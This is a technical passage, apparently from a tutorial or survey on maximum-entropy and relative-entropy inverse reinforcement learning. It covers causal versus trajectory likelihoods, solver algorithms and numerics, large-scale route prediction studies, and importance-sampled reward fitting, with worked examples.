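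They also compared the two approaches on simulated data. Three agents chased or avoided one another on a four-by-four grid, where an attempted move succeeded with a probability between 0.2 and 1, depending on the agent. In each of six settings, they trained on five 40-step trajectories and tested on one. The causal model consistently predicted the agents' actions better than the trajectory formula did. This supports the theory, but the test was small and used artificial agents with very unreliable moves, a condition in which the trajectory formula should do badly.

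### The economists' route to the same equations

Economists arrived at the same recursions without mentioning entropy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains the standard dynamic discrete choice model, in which a person sees a private shock ε(a) attached to each action and picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a). An outside observer cannot see the shocks, so the choices look random. Suppose the shocks are independent over time and across actions, and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) with mean zero and scale 1. Then the expected value of the best option is V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), and the probability of choosing a is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). These are the soft value function and the causal policy, which is why the equivalence Kang proves depends on the conventions for noise.

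Economics and machine learning interpret the equations differently. In the economic model, the average shock on the chosen action is −log π(a | s), so the entropy bonus is a real reward that the observer cannot see. In machine learning, the bonus is usually interpreted as a preference for randomising or a way to allow for mistakes. Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason for people to care about the entropy of their own policy.

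No record of choices can show which of these readings is correct, but the difference matters when someone uses the fitted model to judge a change. For example, closing one of two equally good roads lowers V by ln 2, about 0.69. Drivers have lost something if the randomness reflects private reasons for preferring one road on a given day, but not if it reflects indifference or error.

The economic model also shows that the action-by-action rule described earlier, which uses exp(Q*) with the ordinary optimal value, is inconsistent. A person who follows this rule has shocks today but plans as if there will be none tomorrow.

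### Where the models agree, and what separates them

Under deterministic dynamics the causal model and the trajectory formula are identical. Without discounting, Q(sₜ, aₜ) = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁), where rₜ is the reward at step t. The log-probability of a trajectory is therefore

Σ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)] = Σ [rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)] = θ·f(τ) − V(s₀),

because every intermediate value cancels and V is zero at the end. So P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / exp V(s₀), and the partition function is Z = exp V(s₀). In the two-step example with θ = ln 3, each move contributes ln(1 + 3) to V(s₀), so Z is 4 × 4 = 16, as before. With a discount, as Gleave and Toyer show, the cancellation works only if the log-probability of each action is discounted too, and the result is then no longer a true probability.

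With random outcomes, the cancellation leaves something behind. Q now contains the average of V over the possible next states, but the trajectory contains only the state that occurred. Call the difference luck:

luckₜ = V(sₜ₊₁) − Σ P(s′ | sₜ, aₜ) V(s′).

Repeating the calculation gives the causal probability of a trajectory as

P(τ) = q(τ) · exp(θ·f(τ) − V(s₀) − Σ luckₜ).

Apart from the normalising constant, this is the 2008 formula with luck subtracted from the return. Winning the gamble involves 50.5 units of luck, all of which the 2008 formula attributes to the agent.

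### Why sampling does not remove the flaw

The trajectory formula is attractive for sample-based methods because its dynamics factors cancel. Suppose a sampling policy b generates trajectories in the real environment or a simulator. Each one occurs with probability q(τ) · Π b(aₜ | sₜ), so the importance weight that corrects for the difference is proportional to

q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / [q(τ) Π b(aₜ | sₜ)] = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Π b(aₜ | sₜ).

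Computing this does not require knowing the transition probabilities. The method still makes assumptions about them, however, because the weighted samples estimate averages under the trajectory formula.

In the gamble, for example, suppose b picks each route half the time. The simulator decides the gamble with a fair coin flip, so half of the samples are safe trips, a quarter are wins and a quarter are losses. The weights are 2e¹ for the safe trips and the wins, and 2e⁻¹⁰⁰ for the losses. The losses therefore contribute almost nothing to the average, and the gamble's estimated probability is again one third. More samples make this estimate more precise but don't move it away from one third.

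Correct weights for the causal model must include the factor exp(−Σ luckₜ). Computing this factor requires the soft value function and its average over next states, which is most of what the solver would compute. Gleave and Toyer therefore assume deterministic environments throughout their account of sample-based methods.

### When the error is tolerable

The error depends on how much the future value varies between outcomes of the same action. If an action is equally likely to lead to a value d above or d below its average, then compared with the causal model, the trajectory formula multiplies the action's odds by cosh d = (eᵈ + e⁻ᵈ)/2. This factor is 1.005 for d = 0.1, 1.54 for d = 1, and 74 for d = 5. If every available action has the same spread, the factor cancels and doesn't affect the choice between them, but the formula still predicts good outcomes more often than they occur.

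These values are in units of the fitted reward, whose weights are larger when the demonstrator is more consistent. The same physical noise therefore does more damage with an expert demonstrator than with an erratic one.

The trajectory formula performs worst on rare events. An action with a 1% chance of losing 100 is worth −1 on average, but the formula values it at ln 0.99, about −0.01, and would go no lower however large the loss. A 1% chance of gaining 100 is worth 1 on average, but the formula values it at 95.4. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* warns that policies based on this reasoning can have disastrous outcomes, because the agent plans as if it could remove the unlikely bad ones. The formula might occasionally predict the behavior of people who overrate their luck, but it fixes the amount of optimism in advance instead of learning it from the data.

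The trajectory formula is a reasonable choice for road maps, board puzzles and machines whose small random errors are quickly corrected, but a poor one for medical treatment, driving on ice or anything else where the same action sometimes ends in disaster. For problems between these extremes, the formula can easily be checked by running the fitted policy in a simulator and comparing its average feature counts with those the model predicts. In the gambling example, the model predicts almost no losses, but in the simulator one trip in six ends in a loss.

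## Computing the gradient by solving the decision problem

The gradient of the log-likelihood is the demonstrated feature counts minus the counts expected under the model. One pass through the data gives the demonstrated counts, which stay fixed. The expected counts average over all trajectories, weighted by probabilities that depend on θ, so they must be recomputed after each update to θ.

Even a small update can change behaviour a long way off. If hard left turns become slightly more costly, a driver approaching an awkward junction has a reason to go another way, and so does a driver five miles back whose best route led through it. The probability of any one turn depends on the value of everything that could follow it, and computing those values means solving the decision problem. (The solution needed here is the soft one, which gives every action some probability, not the single best route.)

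### Backward for values, forward for visits

Two routes that meet at the same junction have the same possible continuations. Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 algorithm uses this fact to avoid listing trajectories. It adds up the continuations once per state, working backwards from the end, and then works forwards to find the expected number of visits to each state.

Suppose that the dynamics are deterministic and every trajectory has L steps. Let Zₖ(s) be the sum of exp(return) over all the ways to continue from state s with k steps left. With no steps left there is nothing more to collect, so Z₀(s) = 1. The backward pass then computes, for k = 1 up to L,

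Zₖ(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) · Zₖ₋₁(s′)

Zₖ(s) = Σ Zₖ(s, a),

where s′ is the state that action a leads to, and the sum runs over actions. The last value, for the starting state with all L steps left, is the partition function Z. The logarithm of Zₖ(s) is the soft value function.

The probability of an action is its share of the total, Zₖ(s, a) / Zₖ(s).

The forward pass uses these probabilities to track where the agent is likely to be. Let Dₜ(s) be the probability of being in state s after t steps. D₀ is the starting distribution, and

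Dₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ Dₜ(s) · πₜ(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a),

with the sum over states and actions. Multiplying each Dₜ(s) · πₜ(a | s) by the features of that state and action, and adding up over all steps, gives the expected feature counts.

If outcomes depend partly on chance, the causal model's backward pass needs the soft value recursions, but the forward pass stays the same. Gleave and Toyer present an algorithm of this kind, which repeatedly solves for the soft policy, rolls it forward to get the visits, and takes one gradient step.

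In the two-step example, a right move multiplies a trajectory's weight by e^θ and a left move multiplies it by 1. At θ = 0.50, e^θ is 1.65, so Z₁ = 1 + 1.65 = 2.65 and Z₂ = 2.65 × 2.65 = 7.02. The probability of starting right is 1.65 × 2.65 / 7.02 = 0.62, and the second move goes right with the same probability. The forward pass adds the two probabilities to get an expected count of 1.24 right moves. With the same step size of 1, the gradient of 0.26 moves θ to 0.76, and both passes have to be run again.

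| θ | Z₁ | Z₂ | Probability of right | Expected count | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 2.65 | 7.02 | 0.62 | 1.24 | 0.26 |
| 0.76 | 3.13 | 9.78 | 0.68 | 1.36 | 0.14 |
| 0.89 | 3.45 | 11.88 | 0.71 | 1.42 | 0.08 |

Bringing θ within 0.01 of its final value of ln 3 takes ten updates, each requiring a solution of the decision problem. Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the variance of the feature count, needs only two updates. With many features, it uses the whole covariance matrix, which takes more computation than the feature counts, and each update still requires a new solution.

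### What one solution costs

If any state can follow any other, each backward step needs one term for every combination of state, action and next state. A solution therefore takes O(|S|²|A|L) time, where |S| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions in each. The forward pass has the same time complexity.

Most real problems are much sparser than this dense case. Pittsburgh has 300,000 road segments and 900,000 possible moves between them, so one backward step takes 900,000 terms. A dense problem with as many segments would take about 270 billion terms.

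Routes require computation that the formula leaves out. A trip ends at its destination, so each destination defines a slightly different MDP. These MDPs can share one set of weights, but each must be solved separately at every update. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) ran a backward and a forward pass for each trip in a batch. They suggest merging trips with the same or nearly the same destination, which would reduce the number of passes but make the trips in a batch less varied.

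### Very small numbers and infinite sums

The values Z can become too small for a computer to store, because double-precision arithmetic rounds anything much below e⁻⁷⁴⁴ to zero. If every route from a remote road has a return much below −744, the computed Z for that road is zero, and the action probabilities there become zero divided by zero.

The remedy is to store V = log Z and never compute Z itself. Adding two Zs then requires the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, and the safe way to compute it is to take out the largest term m first:

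log Σ exp(xᵢ) = m + log Σ exp(xᵢ − m).

For x₁ = −1000 and x₂ = −1001, computing the left side as written gives log 0, while the right side gives −1000 + log(1 + e⁻¹) = −999.69. Barnes and colleagues computed all their value functions using the right side. They also tried replacing the backward pass with Arnoldi iteration, a standard eigenvector method, but the software had no logarithmic version. Arnoldi iteration gave good answers close to the destination, but further away it often returned negative values for Z, which are impossible.

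The other numerical problem is that Z can diverge. When trips can have any length, the backward pass repeatedly multiplies by the same matrix, which has an entry exp(r) for each move between two roads. Z is finite if the largest eigenvalue of this matrix, leaving out the destination, is below 1, because the weight of a trip then falls faster with length than the number of trips grows, and infinite if the eigenvalue is above 1. For the driver who can continue in either of two directions at a reward of −c each, the eigenvalue is 2e⁻ᶜ, which gives the earlier condition that c must exceed ln 2.

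Weights reached during training may violate this condition even if the best weights satisfy it. Barnes and colleagues saw large spikes in the training loss when rewards came close to zero, and controlled them by carefully choosing starting weights, learning rates and stopping conditions. A quick check is to add up the exponentiated rewards of the moves out of each road. If every sum is less than 1, Z is finite, because these are the row sums of the matrix and the eigenvalue cannot exceed the largest of them.

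Convergence can be slow even when Z is finite. Each sweep of the backward pass over the states multiplies the error by roughly the second-largest eigenvalue of the full matrix, which includes the destination. Reducing the error a hundredfold takes 44 sweeps when that eigenvalue is 0.9 and 458 when it is 0.99. Setting each road's initial value to the return of its best route, which ordinary route-finding software computes quickly, made training 16% faster with no loss of accuracy.

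### Pittsburgh and its shortlist of routes

Ziebart and colleagues divided the GPS traces of the 25 taxi drivers into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% as too short, cyclic or noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the remaining 7,403. The training set had only about 1,850 trips, but there were just 22 weights to learn. A maximum-margin method predicted routes that shared 75.29% of their distance with the real ones, about midway between the fastest-route prediction and the maximum-entropy model.

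To save time, the researchers restricted the sum to a class of reasonably good routes, which keeps the likelihood concave but changes the fitted weights. Suppose that nobody in the two-step example goes left twice, and that we leave this trajectory out of Z. The expected count becomes (2 + 2e^θ)/(2 + e^θ), which equals 1.5 when θ = ln 2. The fitted weight falls from 1.10 to 0.69 because it no longer has to be large enough to explain why the agent avoids the worst option. Someone who wants the weights for their own sake should therefore report which routes were in the class.

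A shortlist also limits prediction, because a model can't predict a route that isn't on the list, whatever the reward. Barnes and colleagues considered learning to rank the five or so routes that Google Maps already suggests, an approach they attribute to the Pittsburgh study. They rejected it because the route a driver took was often not among those suggested.

The partition values are also useful for predicting a driver's destination from a partial route. If a driver has gone from A to B, the probability of each destination is proportional to its prior probability times Z(B to destination) / Z(A to destination), where each Z sums over the routes between the two places. Starting west makes eastern destinations unlikely, because few good routes to them begin that way. Ziebart and colleagues used this method to predict which of five places a taxi was heading for, without further training.

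### The published algorithms are only approximate

According to Snoswell and colleagues, the 2008 algorithm and a 2010 version compute the expected visits only approximately. The pseudocode of the 2008 algorithm contains two approximations. One is that it uses the action probabilities from the last backward step at every step of the forward pass. That works for trips that last until the driver arrives, but not when the number of steps is limited.

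Imagine a taxi driver with two hours left in a shift. Moving to the airport takes an hour and earns nothing, an hour at the airport earns ln 3, and an hour in town earns nothing. The three possible shifts are to stay in town throughout, to move in the second hour, or to move in the first. Their weights are 1, 1 and 3. The driver should therefore move in the first hour with probability 3/5, and a driver still in town should move in the second hour with probability 1/2, since there is no longer anything to gain. The 2008 algorithm uses 3/5 both times. It gives staying in town throughout a probability of 0.16, when the correct figure is 0.20. (The two-step example hides the problem, because its action probabilities are the same at both moves.)

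The other approximation appears when outcomes are random, because the forward pass uses the true transition probabilities, while the trajectory formula gives lucky outcomes too much probability. For the gamble that pays 1 or −100, the forward pass gives a loss one time in six, as an agent would experience, while the formula gives almost no losses. The approximation is in a sense more realistic than the formula, but it does not compute the gradient of the formula's likelihood.

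The exact method of Snoswell and colleagues is also a forward-backward calculation, and it allows for demonstrations of different lengths. The basic version takes time proportional to L², where L is now the length of the longest demonstration. A faster version takes time proportional to L by padding shorter trajectories to length L with a dummy state that has zero reward. The padding adds nothing to the return, and each trajectory can be padded in only one way, so the probabilities do not change. Because every trajectory then has the same length, one calculation covers them all. If L is 100, this is up to about 100 times faster.

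With padding, the exact version runs in O(|S|²|A|L) time, the same as the approximate algorithms, so there is little reason to accept their errors. But exact inference does not remove the trajectory formula's optimistic bias, so the causal model is still the safer choice on an icy road.

### From one city to the whole world

The Google Maps study used a much larger road network than Pittsburgh's, with 200 million states, and trained on 110 million trips. Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions, each with its own reward model, and merged any road that had only one exit with the road that followed it. Merging roads and storing junctions more compactly made training 2.7 times as fast, with almost no effect on route quality.

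Another solver, which needs less computation, gives soft probabilities to all the options for the first few moves and then assumes that the driver follows the best route for the rest of the trip. With ten soft moves, training was 70% faster than with the full maximum-entropy model, and the predictions were slightly better. The paper suggests that people may plan this way too, weighing many nearby options and approximating beyond them. Training the final model still took 1.4 GPU-years. It predicted the exact route on 49.6% of car trips, compared with 42.8% for a baseline that used travel time with hand-tuned penalties.

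The choice of solver had little to do with this gain. In tests on nine cities with a simple linear reward, the full maximum-entropy model predicted 45.2% of car routes exactly, the action-by-action model 45.2%, and the solver that needs less computation 45.5%. With the largest reward model, which adds a separate learned reward for each stretch of road, the figures were 50.1%, 49.9% and 50.3%. The richer reward raised accuracy by about five percentage points, while the solvers differed by less than half a point. Much of the richer model's advantage may come from correcting errors in the map. In Nottingham, for example, it learned a large positive reward for a road that was wrongly marked as private in the data because of a gate that never closes.

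### Putting a learner in the inner loop

A robot arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds. Dividing each into ten bins gives 10¹⁴ states, and storing one number per state would take 800 terabytes. A finer grid would need far more storage, and a coarser one may be too crude to control the arm. Often nobody knows the transition probabilities either.

The need for known dynamics is the easier problem to remove. *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests fitted value iteration, which estimates values from a sample of observed transitions. With a simulator, one can instead use a model-free reinforcement-learning algorithm as the solver and count the features in the trajectories its policy produces. Both solvers have to run again whenever the reward changes, and the model-free one also has to find good behaviour by trial and error.

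*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how hard the decision problem can be to solve, using the example of a tree with two branches at every step and an expert who always goes left. While the algorithm is still adjusting the reward, it may place a spurious reward of 1 on some other leaf. The learner doesn't know which leaf, so it has to search, and after 20 steps there are about a million leaves. The next update can also move the spurious reward to a different leaf.

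Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the problem is general. In some cases, the standard algorithms need a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of steps just to get within half the best possible return of the expert's return. This is a worst case, and in most real tasks the learner gets some hints along the way. Still, they find it odd to turn imitation, a relatively easy problem, into a series of harder ones. They instead start the learner from states in the demonstrations, so that it does not have to find them by itself. The number of trials then grows only polynomially, but in the worst case small early errors can lower the return by an amount that grows with the square of the number of steps. The method also requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state.

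Adding demonstrations to the learner's memory of past experience can also speed up learning. When *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* did this on four simulated robot tasks, learning was considerably faster, but reaching 90% of the expert's performance still took between 0.7 and 1.5 million simulator steps.

According to *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025), nested training can also be unstable, especially with continuous or high-dimensional states. An imperfect learner can cause this, because errors in its feature counts make the gradient wrong. If the learner in the two-step example is always one update behind, θ goes 0.50, 1.00, 1.26, 1.29, overshooting the correct value of 1.10 before it turns back. With exact solutions, θ rises steadily without overshooting.

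The amount of computation is still a reason to look for alternatives. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) describes the nested loop as computationally demanding because each round contains a full reinforcement-learning run. It notes that some recent methods take only a few steps of policy improvement between reward updates.

### When to solve exactly

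Exact solving is usually the better choice if the dynamics are known, the states are discrete and each state leads to only a few others. It is easy with up to about 10,000 states. Barnes and colleagues found that a standard linear-equation solver can replace the step-by-step forward pass and is faster at this size, but not on larger graphs. The Pittsburgh study suggests that exact solving is also manageable with a few hundred thousand states, at least with a restricted class of routes. With hundreds of millions, it takes a team of engineers and a large cluster, which may be worthwhile for a product as widely used as Google Maps but not for most research projects.

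Exact solving also has advantages unrelated to speed. It gives the partition function, so one can calculate the probability of new trajectories under a model and compare models on that basis. The gradient has no sampling noise, so with a linear reward and deterministic dynamics, a log-likelihood that falls after a small gradient step points to a bug. If the dynamics are stochastic, the solver can use the causal model directly.

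These advantages make a small exact model useful even when the full problem is too large to solve exactly. A robotics team might reduce its problem to a coarse grid with a few thousand states and run both the exact method and its approximate method on it. If the two methods produce different weights, more computing time on the full problem is unlikely to help.

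## Replacing the solver with weighted samples

Expected feature counts are averages over trajectories, so sampling can estimate them. A team that cannot solve its decision problem can run an exploratory policy a few hundred times and count the features in the recorded trajectories. These trajectories come from the wrong distribution, because the exploratory policy doesn't behave as the fitted model would, but importance weights can correct for this. In *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011) turned this idea into a method that fits the reward without known dynamics or a solver.

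Sampling saves computation because every update can reuse the same batch of trajectories. When θ changes, a recorded trajectory's feature counts f(τ) stay the same, so its new return is the dot product θ·f(τ).

### Staying close to a baseline

Choose a baseline policy, and let Q(τ) be the probability of trajectory τ when that policy acts in the real environment. (This Q is a distribution over trajectories and has nothing to do with the action values Q(s, a).) All trajectories have the same number of steps, H. The problem is to

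minimise Σ P(τ) ln [P(τ) / Q(τ)]

subject to |Σ P(τ) fᵢ(τ) − f̃ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every feature i, and Σ P(τ) = 1.

As before, f̃ is the average feature count of the demonstrations. The fitted distribution P should stay as close to the baseline as possible while keeping each expected feature count within a slack εᵢ of f̃ᵢ. This formulation does not require the demonstrator to be optimal.

Statisticians use the same set-up for quite different problems. *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization* (Dudík, Phillips and Schapire, 2007) estimates where bird species live from a small number of sightings. Its counterpart to Q is a default distribution, the estimate one would choose with no sightings.

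### Deriving the model

Each constraint with an absolute value is really two constraints: the expected count must not be too low, and it must not be too high. Give these the multipliers λᵢ⁺ and λᵢ⁻, neither of which can be negative, and write θᵢ = λᵢ⁺ − λᵢ⁻. The count cannot sit at both limits at once, so at least one multiplier is zero and their sum is |θᵢ|. The Lagrangian is then

L = Σ P(τ) ln [P(τ) / Q(τ)] − θ·(Σ P(τ) f(τ) − f̃) − Σ εᵢ|θᵢ| + η(Σ P(τ) − 1).

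Setting the derivative with respect to a single P(τ) to zero gives

ln [P(τ) / Q(τ)] + 1 − θ·f(τ) + η = 0.

With the constants 1 and η absorbed into Z as before, this becomes

P(τ) = Q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ Q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)).

In the maximum-entropy model for deterministic dynamics, the partition function Z was a plain sum over trajectories. Here it is the average of exp(return) over trajectories from the baseline policy, so one can estimate it by running a policy.

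Substituting P back into the Lagrangian leaves a function of θ alone, the dual:

g(θ) = θ·f̃ − ln Z(θ) − Σ εᵢ|θᵢ|.

The best θ maximises g, which is concave. The first two terms are the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations, apart from a constant, and the last is a penalty on large weights. The slope of g in the direction of θᵢ is

f̃ᵢ − Σ P(τ) fᵢ(τ) − αᵢεᵢ,

where αᵢ is 1 if θᵢ is positive and −1 if it is negative. At θᵢ = 0 the penalty has a corner, so g has no single slope there. Any αᵢ between −1 and 1 gives a valid "subgradient", and Boularias and colleagues use 1.

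### How the transition probabilities cancel

The middle term of the subgradient, the expected count, still seems to require the dynamics because Q depends on them. As before, q(τ) is the product of the dynamics factors along τ. Let U(τ) be the product of the baseline's action probabilities along τ, so that Q(τ) = q(τ)U(τ). Let π(τ) be the same product for the sampling policy that collects the data, so that this policy produces τ with probability q(τ)π(τ).

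First, rewrite the average under P as an average under the sampling policy:

Σ P(τ) f(τ) = Σ q(τ)π(τ) · [P(τ) / (q(τ)π(τ))] · f(τ).

The ratio in square brackets is the importance weight. Writing out P gives

P(τ) / (q(τ)π(τ)) = q(τ) U(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / [Z(θ) q(τ) π(τ)] = U(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / [Z(θ) π(τ)].

The factor q(τ) appears above and below the line, and it cancels. Z is still unknown, but the same trick works on it:

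Z(θ) = Σ q(τ) U(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) = Σ q(τ)π(τ) · [U(τ)/π(τ)] exp(θ·f(τ)).

This too is an average under the sampling policy. Given N sampled trajectories τⱼ, define

wⱼ = [U(τⱼ) / π(τⱼ)] · exp(θ·f(τⱼ)).

Then Z is approximately (1/N) Σ wⱼ, the expected count is approximately (1/N) Σ wⱼ f(τⱼ) divided by Z, and the two factors of 1/N cancel:

Σ P(τ) f(τ) ≈ Σ wⱼ f(τⱼ) / Σ wⱼ.

Everything in this formula is known. The analyst chose U, π and θ, and the trajectories supply f. The method never estimates the transition function, although *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the importance sampling as a way to do so. Running the sampling policy in the environment already produces transitions with the right probabilities, so the formula doesn't need to include them.

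The two-step example illustrates the correction, using a baseline that tosses a fair coin at each move, a sampling policy that goes right 80% of the time, and θ = ln 3.

| Trajectory | Sampling probability | U/π | exp(θ·f) | Weight | Probability × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0.04 | 6.25 | 1 | 6.25 | 0.25 |
| left, right | 0.16 | 1.56 | 3 | 4.69 | 0.75 |
| right, left | 0.16 | 1.56 | 3 | 4.69 | 0.75 |
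| right, right | 0.64 | 0.39 | 9 | 3.52 | 2.25 |

The last column adds up to 4. Dividing each entry by that total gives 1/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 9/16, the same probabilities as the exact calculation. A different sampling policy would change the middle columns but not these probabilities, as long as it could produce every trajectory the baseline can.

If the sampling policy is the baseline itself, U/π is 1 and the weight is just exp(θ·f(τ)).

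### The procedure

1. Choose the features, a baseline policy U and a sampling policy π. They can be the same policy.
2. Average the feature counts of the demonstrations to get f̃, and choose a slack εᵢ for each feature.
3. Run π in the environment or a simulator N times, for as many steps as the demonstrations have. For each trajectory, store f(τⱼ) and the ratio U(τⱼ)/π(τⱼ).
4. Start with θ = 0.
5. Compute every weight wⱼ from the stored numbers and divide each by their total.
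6. Subtract the weighted average of the feature counts from f̃. Then subtract εᵢ for each positive weight θᵢ, and add it for each negative one.
7. Move θ a small step in the resulting direction, and go back to step 5 until θ settles.

Only step 3 interacts with the environment. With 1,000 trajectories and 290 features, one pass through steps 5 and 6 takes about 600,000 multiplications, which a laptop does in well under a second. This count doesn't depend on the size of the state space. In principle, the method works just as well with continuous states, where the backward pass would have no table to fill in.

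Using weighted samples introduces sampling error. Suppose ten fair-coin trajectories in the two-step example include three with no right moves, five with one and two with two. The demonstrations average 1.5 right moves, so with no slack the fitted weight is 1.31, whereas the exact weight is 1.10. More samples reduce this error, but the number needed depends heavily on the sampling policy, and a bad policy can make the estimate useless.

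### What the slack does

Exact matching treats the demonstrated average as the true average. Dudík and colleagues note that a sample average almost never equals the true one, so the true distribution usually fails an exact constraint. They add that with many features, the fitted distribution can be confined to values that occurred in the sample. The slack lets the fit ignore differences from the demonstrated average that could easily be due to chance.

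In the dual, the slack becomes the ℓ1 penalty Σ εᵢ|θᵢ|, which pulls every weight towards zero. If the demonstrations in the two-step example average 1.5 and ε is 0.1, the fit stops when the expected count reaches 1.4, and θ is 0.85. Without the slack, θ would be 1.10.

It also sets some weights to exactly zero. If the demonstrations average 1.05 right moves and the fair-coin baseline averages 1, the baseline already satisfies the constraint, and no reward is needed to explain the difference. (The subgradient steps above tend to hop back and forth across zero in this case, so a program should either shrink its steps or set such weights to zero explicitly.)

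The penalty keeps weights from growing without bound. When every demonstration goes right twice, exact matching sends θ to infinity. With a slack of 0.1, the expected count only has to reach 1.9, so each move goes right with probability 0.95. That requires e^θ = 19, so θ = ln 19, or about 2.94. The weight depends on the slack (ε = 0.01 would give 5.29), so anyone who reports the weight should also report the slack.

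So how large should the slack be? Boularias and colleagues suggest a formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average can stray:

εᵢ = √(−ln(1 − δ) / 2n) · (1 + γ + … + γᴴ) · (largest value of fᵢ − smallest value of fᵢ).

Here n is the number of demonstrations and δ is the confidence level. The paper calls δ an upper bound on the probability of error, but the formula makes sense only if δ is the confidence, since a δ near zero gives almost no slack.

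The resulting slack is large. With 10 demonstrations, a horizon of 40 steps, a discount of 0.99 and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.387 and the sum of discounts is 33.8. For a feature that is either 0 or 1 at each step, the slack is therefore about 13 on a count that can be at most 34. Reducing it to 1.3 would take 1,000 demonstrations. If the feature can occur only once in a trajectory, such as crossing a finish line for the first time, the count cannot exceed 1. A constraint with a slack of 13 is then always satisfied, so the weight is always zero. Using the range of the count itself, which is 1, instead of the sum of discounts would reduce the slack to 0.39.

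Even that version is very conservative. For five demonstrations of the two-step example that all go right twice, it gives a slack of about 1.1. The fair-coin baseline differs from the demonstrated count by 1, which is within the slack, so the fitted weight is zero. Yet a fair coin gives ten right moves in a row less than once in a thousand tries. Boularias and colleagues do not report the slack they used in their tests. It is probably better to choose ε by checking how well the fitted model predicts demonstrations held back from fitting.

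Dudík and colleagues prove that, with this penalty and a finite set of features between 0 and 1, the extra log loss from fitting to m samples grows at most in proportion to √(ln k / m), where k is the number of features. Going from 29 features to 290 raises this factor by only 30%. But the proof assumes that the partition function Z is computed exactly, so it doesn't cover the error from estimating Z with sampled trajectories.

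Boularias and colleagues also state that the return of the policy extracted from P differs from the expert's by at most Σ εᵢ|θᵢ|. This bound holds under deterministic dynamics. Under random dynamics, P has the same flaw as the trajectory formula. It can match the counts by making lucky transitions more probable than they are, and a policy extracted from it may then miss the counts by more than the slack.

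### The baseline changes the reward

The baseline affects the answer, while the sampling policy affects only how accurately it is estimated. Suppose again that the demonstrations average 1.5 right moves, with no slack. The fitted model must go right with odds of 3 to 1 at each move, and those odds equal the baseline's odds multiplied by e^θ.

| Baseline goes right | Baseline odds | θ | Best policy for θ alone |
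|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 1 | ln 3 = 1.10 | always right |
| 75% of the time | 3 | 0 | any |
| 80% of the time | 4 | ln(3/4) = −0.29 | always left |

All three rows describe the same demonstrations and predict exactly the same behaviour, but the learned reward is positive in the first row, zero in the second and negative in the third. An optimiser given only the learned reward of −0.29 would go left twice, although the demonstrator went right three times in four.

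The weights measure how the demonstrator differs from the baseline. Osa and colleagues note that using a non-uniform baseline is equivalent to adding one more feature, the logarithm of the baseline's probability, with its weight fixed at 1. In the last row, that feature contributes ln 4 for each right move relative to a left one. Adding this to ln(3/4) gives ln 3, as in the first row. A reward passed to a solver therefore needs to include the baseline term, unless the baseline is uniform.

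A uniform baseline isn't fully neutral, because it depends on how the actions are listed. If a designer splits "left" into two buttons that do the same thing, an agent that presses buttons at random goes right only a third of the time, and θ rises from ln 3 to ln 6. With continuous actions, the choice of baseline is even less obvious, because a uniform distribution over a robot's accelerations isn't uniform over its positions.

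An informative baseline makes sense when differences from it matter. If the baseline is the average taxi driver, the weights would show what is unusual about a particular driver. A robotics team might instead choose a policy it knows to be safe, so that the fitted behaviour departs from it only where the demonstrations require. But the baseline must give some probability to everything the demonstrator does. If the baseline never goes right, Q is zero for every trajectory with a right move, and no finite weight can make P positive for those trajectories.

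### When trajectories differ in length

Snoswell and colleagues showed that the maximum-entropy formula has the same form, with q(τ) alone as its reference distribution. The two models therefore agree under a uniform baseline if every trajectory has the same length and every state has the same number of actions.

The two models disagree when trajectory lengths vary. Suppose there are two actions at each step. A uniform baseline gives a particular one-step sequence of actions a probability of 1/2, and a particular ten-step sequence 1/1024. With deterministic dynamics and equal returns, the relative-entropy model makes the short trajectory 512 times as likely as the long one, while the maximum-entropy model makes them equally likely. For the two trajectories to be equally likely under the relative-entropy model, the long one would need a return higher by 9 ln 2, about 6.2. If the features include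 the number of steps, the weight on that feature can offset the difference; otherwise, the other weights will be distorted.

Sampling also works for the maximum-entropy model, with 1 in place of U(τ), so that the weights are exp(θ·f(τ))/π(τ). The factor 1/π(τ) grows with length, since each extra action makes π(τ) smaller, although Snoswell and colleagues warn that sampling may be biased towards short trajectories because they will have larger weights. A finite sample can still underrepresent long trajectories. If the sampling policy stops with probability 1/2 at every step, fewer than one trajectory in a thousand continues ten times or more, so most long trajectories are missing from the sample. Snoswell and colleagues left a comparison between the sampled version and their exact algorithm to future work.

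### One solution at the end

The procedure returns only a reward. Turning it into a policy still requires a solver, or a reinforcement-learning run if the dynamics are unknown. The weighted samples can't replace this step, because they show which recorded trajectories are likely under the model but not how to act in states that don't appear in any of them.

The method solves the decision problem only once, after fitting, instead of repeatedly during fitting. If solving it even once is infeasible, the learned reward can still be used to score behaviour, but not to produce it.

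This also makes such methods harder to test, since a bad policy may come from a bad reward or from a bad solver. On their two smaller problems, Boularias and colleagues gave the solver the true transition probabilities at this last stage. Their scores on those problems therefore measure how good the rewards were, not how well a pipeline that is model-free from start to finish would perform.

### A racetrack, a grid and a toy

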